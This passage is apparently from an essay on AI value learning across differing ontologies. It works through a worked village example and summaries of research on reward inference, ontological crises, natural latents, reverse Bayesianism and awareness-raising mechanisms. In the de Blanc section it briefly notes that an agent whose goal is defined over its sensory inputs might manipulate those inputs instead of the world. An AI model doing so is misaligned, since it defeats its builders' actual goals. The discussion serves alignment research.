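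In one of their examples, an evaluator reads four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The feedback is then compatible with a reward function that favours vulnerabilities, because the evaluator never reacted to one. Adding a fifth piece, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier one. This remedy wouldn't work for Ana if she is sure that no being exists, because her feedback never depends on h, but that does no harm if she is right.

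A developer rarely knows a person's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if its own ambiguity disappears. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of a large pretrained model, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator. Such a model might already contain a feature for river beings, so the developer wouldn't need to think of it. But the prompt would have to make the model share the evaluator's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it.

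Their theory also concerns one evaluator whose mistakes the developer wants to correct. With two villagers, the developer could use a separate ε for each, but would still have to choose λ, the features that are really present. Suppose λ contains no being. The developer, having learned that Ben puts −3 on harm and nothing on disturbance, would calculate the dam's true value for him as 2 − 3 × 0 = 2, the same as for Ana. Ben's objection would disappear even though the developer had correctly inferred both his beliefs and his values.

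### Options the person never considered

People also choose from the options that occur to them, which may differ from the options the learner assumes they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

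The same mistake could make the developer miss the being in Ben's world model. Suppose Ben chooses the channel from the three original works, but the developer assumes that he also considered the dam with the rite. If we extend the logistic rule to several options, Ben's choice from the original three has a probability of 0.55 under both his world model and Cleo's, so it doesn't favor either. If the developer wrongly includes the dam with the rite, the probability is 0.16 under Ben's model and 0.49 under Cleo's. A developer who started at even odds would then give Ben's model, the correct explanation, a probability of only 25%.

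Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in four simulated grids with patches of lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those she had considered, and a robot inferred what she valued while assuming she had considered a different set. Regret was the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the right set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

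| Robot's assumed set | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's routes and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| All of the person's routes and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's routes and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some of the person's routes and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the robot usually did no worse. The high mean in the last row came from a few very bad trials, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In that situation, the person's choice can be the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot concludes that she wants the opposite of what she really wants. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that she had rejected a route that avoided both the goal and the lava, and its regret was 0.666.

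Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the last row less likely. However, they chose most of the sets at random, and people's omissions are unlikely to be random. Someone whose ontology doesn't include the being won't think of any way to protect it, so a longer list could add many options that she never rejected. The developer could avoid some of the guesswork by showing people the options and asking which ones they had considered. Omissions from the developer's own list are easier to notice, because if Ben proposes a rite that isn't on it, the developer knows that the list is incomplete.

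### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Before any of this work, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred people's preferences along with two biases, short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting of the future. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could infer both without assuming which biases people have. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's mistakes. They assume the learner already knows how the person behaves in every situation and only has to work out the two parts.

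They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour. In the valley, Ben might value the options at −1, 0.5 and 0 and try to pick the best. He might value them at 1, −0.5 and 0 and try equally hard to pick the worst. Or he might value nothing and choose out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same answers to every question, including the one about the rite.

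Preferring the simplest explanation may favour the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. A program for the observed behaviour needs very little extra code to become one for the habit explanation, so that explanation is close to the simplest possible. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person's values and biases is more complicated than these degenerate explanations.

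Armstrong and Mindermann's planner includes a person's false beliefs, so joint inference, which separates out the world model, adds another unknown without removing the problem. Their proof also covers explanations people give when asked, because speaking is behaviour too. The developer has to assume something like "Ben usually means what he says". Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

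Later work has mostly supplied assumptions of this kind. Freedman and colleagues use a framework, published by Jeon, Milli and Dragan in 2020, that treats demonstrations, corrections and other feedback as approximately rational choices from a known set. Lang and Forré assume a known model of the person's beliefs. They also mention work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) that tries to influence evaluators so that their choices fit the learner's model. This influence could make the data easier to interpret, but in the valley it might also train Ben to answer as though he shared Ana's ontology.

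### Unfamiliar ontologies and human error

A learner that allows for mistakes can treat an unfamiliar ontology as a mistake. If its state space contains no being, the learner has to treat Ben's concern as either a strange preference or an error, and a developer who wants to help people get what they really want will usually correct errors. The calculation that gave Ben a true value of 2 for the dam made this correction. Judgements about error also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A developer's idea of a reasonable explanation could therefore be specific to their own culture.

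Some world models do predict worse than others. The evaluators were wrong about the robot hand, and a reward model that treated their belief as an equally good account of the scene would be useless to them. Ben's world model can fail in the same way. If engineers had built 20 similar dams on rivers where people also believed there were beings, and only two springs had dried up, Ben's prediction that the spring will certainly dry up would look poor, while Ana's estimate of 10% would look about right.

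This evidence counts against Ben's belief that harming the being dries up the spring, or that dams harm such beings. It counts less against the being's existence, and not at all against his view that harming it would be bad. If he thinks the being has no observable effects, no record of springs can show whether it exists. Good predictions also don't show that a model is complete. The shopper who had never heard of the ozone hypothesis could still predict the price and smell of her spray can.

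The developer could treat a belief as an error only when it leads to a particular prediction that has failed, and apply the same test to Ana's model and the learner's own. Otherwise, the developer should keep the two world models separate. Even if Ben's belief fails the test, he might not want the dam after giving up the belief. He might come to value the undisturbed river for its own sake, as Cleo does, so the developer would have to ask him again.

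### A simple experiment

No known experiment trains a reward model on parties with different ontologies, though one may exist under another name. Marklund and colleagues offer proofs and small worked examples, as do Lang and Forré. Freedman and colleagues ran experiments, but with simulated people who differ in the options they consider. We therefore don't know how well joint inference would work for people like Ana and Ben.

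The simplest test would use simulated villagers. A researcher could generate one dataset from Anas and Bens and another from Anas and Cleos, using only the three original works. The researcher could then train an ordinary reward model, a personalised model with separate scores for each villager, and a joint model that considers state spaces with and without a being. All three should fail to tell the datasets apart at first. The next step would be to add predictions about the spring, explanations, or a few choices involving the rite, and measure how much each kind of feedback improves the models' predictions for villagers who haven't been asked about the rite.

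The researcher should also repeat the test after removing the being from the joint model's candidates, since it would probably be missing in practice. The joint model might then treat Ben's answers as noise, wrongly infer that he likes rites, or fit so badly that the researcher notices something is missing. Only the last outcome would prompt anyone to revise the state space.

A version with real people could use a game about an invented valley. The researcher would tell some players that they lose points if a creature in the river is harmed, and others that they lose points for disturbing the river, and so would know the right answer for every player. But players can learn such rules in a few minutes, and may explain them more readily than villagers would explain a belief they grew up with.

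## Translating values from one ontology into another

Suppose joint inference has worked, and the developer knows the states in Ben's model and how much he values each one. Ben's utility function still covers only those states. If the system that manages the river uses a planning model that has no being in it, the developer has to work out what Ben's utilities imply for the states of that model.

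A single agent faces the same difficulty when it replaces its own world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and in its model temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead. Ben could make the same complaint about a system that only stopped him from seeing the harm.

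### De Blanc's method

The agent has an old ontology O₀, with a utility function U over its states, and a new ontology O₁ that it now considers more accurate. Both are models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the world moves to some state, and the agent receives an observation. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two ontologies share actions and observations.

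De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it can spread a new state over several old states with different probabilities. The agent then values each new state s at the average utility of the old states t that φ assigns to it:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over the states t in O₀.

To choose φ, he adds a map in the opposite direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. The agent could predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold if the agent starts from the old model. De Blanc therefore chooses the two maps that minimise

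Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly a probability distribution q approximates another distribution p. It is zero when the two match, grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p, and is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. For matrices, de Blanc sums the divergences of the columns.

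| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) | Errors when the old model simulates the new model's changes of state |
| D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) | Errors when the old model predicts the new model's observations |
| Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) | Errors when the new model simulates the old model's changes of state |
| D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹) | Errors when the new model predicts the old model's observations |

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the sizes of the matrices clash. The version above follows his description in words.)

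The objective includes neither utilities nor the names of the states. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that models that differ only in their labels match exactly, and models that are nearly the same match nearly exactly.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. He thinks the agent should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, to the location one step before it, and that any other answer would be counterintuitive.

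A simple hill-climbing program, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a random starting guess, found several different local optima. The best result of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the two corridors match, and the new middle location is split about evenly between the two old inner ones. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the composed utility function gives 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc wanted. If the goal had been to stand at the third old location, the new fourth location would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

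De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the end locations, but the new middle location returns to itself only 28% of the time. The simulation is also inaccurate there. A step to the right from the middle always leads to the fourth location, but the translated prediction gives that outcome only a 36% chance and puts the agent at the right end about half the time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it applies only to a certain class of models and is too slow for large ones, and says he hopes to raise the problem, not settle it.

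### Translating Ben's values into Ana's ontology

Extending the method to two people means putting Ben's ontology in place of O₀, because his utilities are the ones to translate, and Ana's in place of O₁. Unlike de Blanc's agent, which has decided that its new ontology is better, Ben has not decided that Ana's ontology is better than his. The developer would be translating his values into a model that he thinks leaves something out.

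To keep the calculation short, we leave out the channel and allow only two actions, building the dam and building it after the rite. Ana's model has two states, "no dam" and "dam". Ben thinks the dam will harm the being unless the rite comes first, so his model has three states: "no dam", "dam, being harmed" and "dam, being safe". Nothing changes after the dam is built, and the valley looks the same to everyone whether or not the being is harmed.

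The observations force φ to match "no dam" with "no dam", and to divide Ana's "dam" between Ben's two dam states. Let q be the share that goes to "being harmed". The part of the objective that depends on q is then

−3 log q − 3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 1/2. The translated value of a dam is therefore 2 − 3 × 1/2 = 0.5, however the villagers build it. Ben's own totals are −1 without the rite and 2 with it. The translation has replaced them with a single number between the two and removed his reason for wanting the rite. Swapping the labels "harmed" and "safe" would not change the expression, so nothing in the objective could have preserved the distinction.

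If Ben's model had only one dam state, in which the being is harmed, φ would match Ana's "dam" with that state and preserve his −1. But the translation would be wrong as soon as someone proposed the rite, and so would a reward model trained only on the three original works.

Part of the value can survive if harm to the being affects something that both people predict. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect an unused spring to dry up after a plain dam, but give it only a 10% chance of drying up after a dam with the rite. Ben thinks harming the being dries up the spring, while Ana thinks the rite helps only because people hold it in the wet season. Her model now has separate states for a dam with a dry spring and a dam with a flowing one. The best φ maps the flowing spring to Ben's "being safe" and gives the dry spring a 59% chance of meaning harm. The translated values are about 0.2 for the plain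 dam and 1.8 for the dam with the rite, so roughly half of the original gap of 3 survives.

This only works because Ana and Ben agree about what will happen to the spring. If Ben is certain it will dry up after a plain dam and Ana gives that a 10% chance, matching dry with dry and flowing with flowing makes the first sum in the objective infinite, because Ben's model rules out a flowing spring and Ana's doesn't. The program would have to distort the map to keep the sum finite. De Blanc expected his two models to be similar because both describe the same reality, but people who disagree about what exists may also disagree about what will happen.

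Translation in the opposite direction is easier. The developer can turn every state in Ben's model into one of Ana's by erasing the being, so her utilities carry over to his model without loss. This is a reason to plan with the richer model, if the developer has one and both villagers accept it.

### Finding what a concept refers to

De Blanc's method requires a list of the states in each model. A developer usually has no such list for Ben's model and no readable one for a large trained model. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a person's concepts refer to in a learner's model, even as that model changes.

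*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the difficulty with an example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. The programmers might define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Even if they do, they may not know where the agent's model represents them. Suppose they build the agent so that it can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it may be that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating the physics it observes. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

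Such an agent behaves exactly as if it cared only about indivisible carbon, since its choices, like a denier's, can't show whether it rules something out or doesn't care about it. We would want it to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says no formula for it is known. It is hard partly because a new ontology raises questions the old one didn't. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't determine whether it counts. Similarly, chimpanzees have some but not all of the mental abilities we value in a person, so any rule for translating "person" into brain regions and abilities also determines how much chimpanzees matter. If Ben's being turned out to be a colony of eels, the developer would have to ask whether harming a tenth of the eels harms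 the being, a question Ben might never have considered. The agent could ask the programmers, but this would help only if it can still identify them in its new model.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, describes the difficulty in terms of latent variables, quantities that a model infers but nobody observes directly. A person's values are mostly about latent variables, such as whether a friend is happy, and they concern the real state of those variables, not the person's estimate of it. A system that learned values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds could conclude that people only mind mass killings that appear in the news. But it isn't always possible to optimise for the real state instead. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable they care about. A system that plans with the person's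 model may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the person's utility function may be undefined in that model.

Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable for some concepts. Someone with a completely different world model could still notice trees, since examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. So a full solution would have to determine whether a concept corresponds to anything, and if so, to what.

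A review published with *The Pointers Problem* notes how similar this is to de Blanc's crisis and suggests thinking of the person as still learning. The person starts with a vague ontology in which the rewards are fixed. Every detailed hypothesis the person might come to believe must include an interpretation map, which assigns each of the hypothesis's states to a state in the vague ontology. Each detailed state has the same reward as the vague state it maps to, so the utility function applies to every hypothesis from the start.

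This would spare the developer a crisis each time the model changes, but somebody still has to choose the map. If Ben's vague ontology only has states where the being is harmed or safe, a hypothesis in which the being doesn't exist must map to one of them. Mapping it to "safe" makes the dam worth 2, mapping it to "harmed" makes it worth −1, and Ben might reject both. His ontology could include a third state for "there never was a being", but he would need to have given it a value.

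### Natural latents

De Blanc searches for the best available map between two particular models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that a translation exists without knowing the other agent's model. They have in mind humans and AI systems, people from different cultures, and scientists who want their concepts to survive in later theories.

They assume that two people make predictions about at least two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and that each person explains the relation between the two with a latent variable. Call Ben's latent variable Λ. There are three conditions:

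1. Agreement on observables: both people give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
2. Mediation: in each person's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once that person's latent variable is known, so the variable accounts for everything the two have in common.
3. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizeable part of the gas reveals the temperature of the whole, and given that temperature, the detailed states of two distant parts are nearly independent.

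Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Ben can guarantee that Λ is a function of Ana's latent variable, whatever variable she uses, if and only if Λ is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Ana's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Ben can work out Λ from either observable alone, Λ is part of what they share, so her variable determines it. Conversely, Ana could use X₁ itself as her latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, or she could use X₂ for the same reason. The guarantee covers both choices only if Λ is a function of each observable, which is redundancy.

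The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits. The approximate version matters in practice because exact natural latents are rare. They exist only if the two observables share some quantity that can be calculated from either of them and are otherwise independent.

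The theorem can apply to an entity that only one party recognises. Suppose Ben believes that two springs on opposite sides of the valley run cloudy when the being is distressed and clear when it is calm. Ana expects the same pattern but attributes it to mud from upstream. If the springs are otherwise independent, the being's distress is a natural latent in Ben's model, so the mud variable in Ana's model must determine it. The developer could then use that variable to work out when Ben would think the being was distressed.

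But the translation carries over only the information. Ana could accept that "mud upstream" and "the being is distressed" always occur together and still see no reason to avoid mud. The match may also break down when someone intervenes. If engineers installed filters that kept both springs clear, Ana might consider the problem solved, while Ben might think the being was still distressed and the filters only hid it. The theorem applies to a single set of shared predictions, and Ana and Ben may not share predictions about the filters.

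A being that leaves no trace fails the redundancy condition, because neither spring would show the being's state unless that state never changed. Ben then has no guarantee that Ana has a matching concept, and she can explain everything she observes with a variable unrelated to the being. A particular listener might still have a matching concept, for instance from a similar tradition, but Ben couldn't count on it. A being whose effects only Ben predicts fails the agreement condition, although the two villagers could still use the theorem for other things they predict alike.

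Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate should look for natural latents and use words for them. This is good advice for words like "spring" and "dam", but it doesn't help when someone values something that has no counterpart in the other person's model.

### When nothing corresponds

People can go on valuing something after they learn what it is made of, even if the discovery seems to show that it doesn't exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members would do better to conclude that valuable things can have parts, and go on valuing warmth, than to despair because heat isn't a basic part of the universe. Ben could likewise go on valuing his being if it turned out to be a colony of eels.

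Deciding what to do is harder if the being that someone believes lives in the river doesn't exist. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist either. Someone who valued caloric could instead value the most similar real thing, perhaps electricity, but that would be a strange substitute. Protecting an otter because it is the most being-like thing in the river could be a similar mistake. Three other answers are more plausible: dropping the value, keeping it on the condition that its object exists, or transferring it to what the belief did for the person.

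Readers who discussed Wentworth's ghost example disagreed over whether it was a problem. One saw no crisis, since a person can hold a conditional value, wanting ghosts to be happy if there are any, without believing that there are. Another replied with a harder case, in which a person justifies almost every value by the need to please the ancestors and then stops believing that the ancestors survive. This person could give up everything that depended on the ancestors, keep the same values without that justification, keep a more abstract idea of honouring the ancestors, or keep most of their values and revise those that the old belief had distorted. Treating these values as purely conditional would leave the person with almost nothing to act on, even though they may still care about their family and their duties.

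The table shows Ben's totals under each answer. For the conditional answer, p is the probability that there is a being. The last two rows are examples of what the belief might have done for Ben. It might have made him protect the river from disturbance, or given the villagers a rite to perform together, which he values at 1.

| Answer | Dam | Channel | Nothing | Dam with rite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
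| Drop the value | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep it conditional, p = 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep it conditional, p = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Carry it over to the undisturbed river | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Carry it over to the shared rite | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Dropping the value makes Ben's totals the same as Ana's, and he has no preference about the rite. This is reasonable if he cared about the being only for its own sake and is now certain that it doesn't exist.

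At p = 0, the conditional answer gives the same totals as dropping the value, but it also records what Ben would want if new evidence appeared. At any higher p, it recommends the free rite as a precaution. It is the only one of the three answers that Ben could accept while he still believes in the being, because setting p to 1 restores his original totals. The developer then has to decide whose p to use, which a policy that needs no translation would not require.

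Translating Ben's value can lead to either the channel or the dam with the rite, depending on what the belief did for him, which an observer could easily misjudge. If he cared about an undisturbed river, he would be like Cleo. Translation can also bring people's values closer together. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of an egoist and a utilitarian who both come to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but a reasonable egoist would begin to care about people who are partly the same person as the egoist, and so move closer to the utilitarian.

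We can't use consistency to choose between the answers. Arbital illustrates this with a person who defines goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. This person could mourn God's absence as a loss that nothing can replace, apply the definition to whatever most resembles a God, or return to the moral feelings that came before the definition and apply them to a world without God. Each position is stable, because someone who fully held it wouldn't want to leave it. According to Arbital, most people would probably find the return to earlier feelings the most attractive, because the definition was based on a factual mistake.

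The strongest objection to going back is that people can reach good values through false beliefs. Arbital mentions that Christian theology helped bring about opposition to slavery, and a person who stopped believing in souls would not want to reconsider slavery from scratch. Ben's belief may similarly have taught him to think about people downstream, and he may want to keep that concern. But many moral theories are incoherent or harmful, so a rule that preserved all of them would preserve their errors too. If Ben's belief had also taught him that a certain family angers the being and should have no water, he might be glad to lose that part.

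Some readers who discussed the ghost example concluded that nobody should impose a general answer, because people have preferences about how to revise their values. On this view, the developer should learn which revisions Ben would endorse on reflection. Ben can say what he would want if the being did not exist, but he would have to guess how he would feel after losing a belief he has always held.

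## Making the parties aware of each other's outcomes before they report preferences

Translating the villagers' values doesn't change what the villagers know. The developer could instead tell each villager what the others recognise, and then ask everyone again. If Ana has never heard of the being, she hasn't considered Ben's objection to the dam, so she may rank the options differently once she knows about the being. Economists have studied how people's beliefs should change when they hear of a new possibility, and how to get people to mention the possibilities they know about.

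### How old beliefs make room for a new possibility

Under Bayes' rule, evidence rules out some states, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. The rule doesn't cover a person who hears of a state she had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when she becomes aware of new states, the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

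Suppose a pool in the river stays cold all summer, and Ana has thought of two explanations. She considers an underground spring twice as likely as shade from the cliffs, so she gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Ben then tells her that the being keeps the pool cold. If Ana gives his explanation a probability of 0.4, she has 0.6 left for the other two. To keep their odds at 2 to 1, she must give 0.4 to the spring and 0.2 to the shade.

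The rule follows from an axiom called awareness consistency. Under this axiom, if two options differ only in states the person already knew about, her preference between them stays the same after the discovery. Before Ben spoke, Ana was indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if the spring is the cause and a bet that pays 2 if the shade is, since each was worth 2/3 to her. Suppose neither bet pays anything if the being is the cause. The bets still differ only in the old states, so she must still be indifferent. If her new probabilities are s for the spring and t for the shade, then s × 1 = t × 2, and the odds are still 2 to 1. The argument also assumes that she values the payments as she did before. This follows from a second axiom, invariant risk preferences, under which her ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes stays the same as her awareness grows.

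Karni and Vierø define a state as a list of what each available action would lead to. Two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states, while discovering a third action splits each of the original four into two. After such a split, a similar axiom preserves the odds between the original states, with the probability of each now being the total for its two new states.

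They also apply the rule to people who had ruled something out and then changed their minds. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, but under reverse Bayesianism a denier who comes to accept the being can assign it probability taken proportionally from all her other possibilities. But she would need a reason to change her mind, and just hearing about the being again doesn't give her one.

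### What the rule leaves open

The rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is. If Ana gives the being a probability of n, she must give the spring 2(1 − n)/3 and the shade (1 − n)/3, but n could be 0.01 or 0.9. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to predict Ana's vote. If she agrees with Ben about the risks and how bad the harm would be, she prefers the dam when n is below 0.4 and the channel when n is above it. At 0.4, the value in the example, both are worth 0.8 to her. The rule fixes only the odds between the spring and the shade, which don't affect her choice, so the developer still has to ask her.

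Later work has both tightened and loosened the predictions. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that further restricts the new probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the rule so that a discovery can also rule out states the person had thought possible.

Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to keep the old odds. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and has considered only thrillers and comedies. If this person realises that the film could be a drama, or that its language could be easy or difficult, it seems reasonable to keep the odds of German to French at 2 to 1. But they argue that rationality does not always require this. In their view, a person whose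 awareness grows replaces the whole space of possibilities and may come to understand the old propositions differently, so there is no clear line between the beliefs that the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

Suppose Ana expects a village vote and thinks the dam is twice as likely to win as the channel. When somebody mentions a being in the river, she realises that her neighbours may vote to protect it. This gives her a reason to expect more votes for the channel but not for the dam. She should probably lower the odds on the dam, even though she had already thought of both results.

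A defender of the rule could answer that Ana has not only added a possibility but also learned that people in the valley talk about a being, which is ordinary evidence about how they will vote. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani by similarly separating two stages, first revising what one is aware of and then extending one's beliefs to it. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that orthodox Bayesian theory can already handle such cases, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one already had. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, thinks we still lack a satisfactory account, and asks whether the usual arguments about how to respond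 to evidence can help supply one.

The rule also assumes that people trust their old odds, even after finding that they had overlooked something. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that a slight doubt about those odds can be enough to change the odds a person acts on. Suppose Ana has 90% confidence in even odds between two possibilities and 10% confidence in odds of 2 to 1, and acts on whichever opinion she trusts most. She then hears of something new. She sees ten ways to extend the even odds to include it, and each gets 9% of her confidence. She considers only one way to extend the 2 to 1 odds, which gets the full 10%. She now acts on odds of 2 to 1, so an observer would think she had broken the rule, although she followed it for each opinion. If she had averaged her opinions both before and after, instead of acting on only one, her odds would have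 stayed the same.

The developer's safest course is to use the old odds as a first guess and ask again about anything that matters to the decision.

### A villager who gains by silence

The developer can't tell Ana about the being until someone mentions it. Ben will, because he wants to protect it. But suppose the only person who knows about it is Dan, who shares Ben's beliefs about the being but doesn't mind if it is harmed. Dan values the dam at 2, the channel at 1 and doing nothing at 0. If Ana heard about the being, she would come to share Ben's views, and her totals for the three options would change from 2, 1 and 0 to −1, 0.5 and 0.

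Suppose the village asks Ana and Dan for their totals and chooses the option with the highest sum. If Dan says nothing about the being, the dam wins with a sum of 4, and he gets 2. If he mentions it, the sums become 1 for the dam, 1.5 for the channel and 0 for doing nothing. The channel wins, and he gets 1. Dan therefore gains 1 by keeping quiet, while Ana gets a dam that she would value at −1 if she knew what he knows.

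*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One bidder values an object at 2. Another values it at 1 but would value it at 3 if she knew of a certain possibility. If the first bidder stays silent, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he mentions the possibility, the other bidder wins and he gains nothing. Economists usually favour this auction because no bidder can do better than bidding their true value. When the first bidder stays silent, both bid what they think the object is worth to them, but he wins it even though the other bidder would value it more if she knew of the possibility.

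### The mechanism, round by round

Pram and Schipper's solution is to let people revise their reports after hearing what others have thought of, and to pay them for raising new possibilities. A mediator runs the procedure, which they call a dynamic direct elaboration mechanism.

In the first round, each person reports how they value the options, in as much detail as they can. In one example, two sellers submit costs for a building project. The first has thought of items a and b, and reports costs of 23 and 41. The second has thought of b and c, and reports 38 and 29. The mediator combines the lists and tells both sellers that the project involves a, b and c. This pooled awareness level is higher than either seller's own.

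In the second round, everyone elaborates on their first report, covering at least the items on the pooled list. They can add items but can't change what they already reported. The first seller adds a cost of 16 for item c, which brings the total to 80. Someone who held a possibility back in the first round can still add it, and the mediator then passes it on. The procedure ends when nobody changes their report. If everyone is honest from the start, it takes at most three rounds, and the last only confirms that nobody has anything to add.

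The mediator then chooses the option with the highest total value according to the final reports. Each person pays a standard charge, named after Edward Clarke, for any loss that their report causes to the others by changing the decision. If only one person was first to report the full pooled list, that person receives a reward for raising awareness. The reward is at least as large as the most they could have gained by staying silent, across all the values that people might have. In the general version, the other participants share the cost of this reward equally.

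The table applies the mechanism to Ana and Dan, assuming the totals above are the only ones they could have. It measures Ana's results by the values she has once she knows about the being.

| | Dan stays silent | Dan mentions the being |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Dam | Channel |
| Value of the choice to Dan | 2 | 1 |
| Value of the choice to Ana | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ana's charge for changing the decision | 0 | 1 |
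| Reward that Ana pays to Dan | 0 | 1 |
| Dan's final result | 2 | 2 |
| Ana's final result | −1 | −1.5 |

Ana pays the first charge because without her report the village would build the dam, which Dan values at 1 more than the channel. Dan pays no charge because the channel is Ana's first choice anyway. His reward of 1 equals what he loses by speaking, so he no longer gains by staying silent.

### What Pram and Schipper prove

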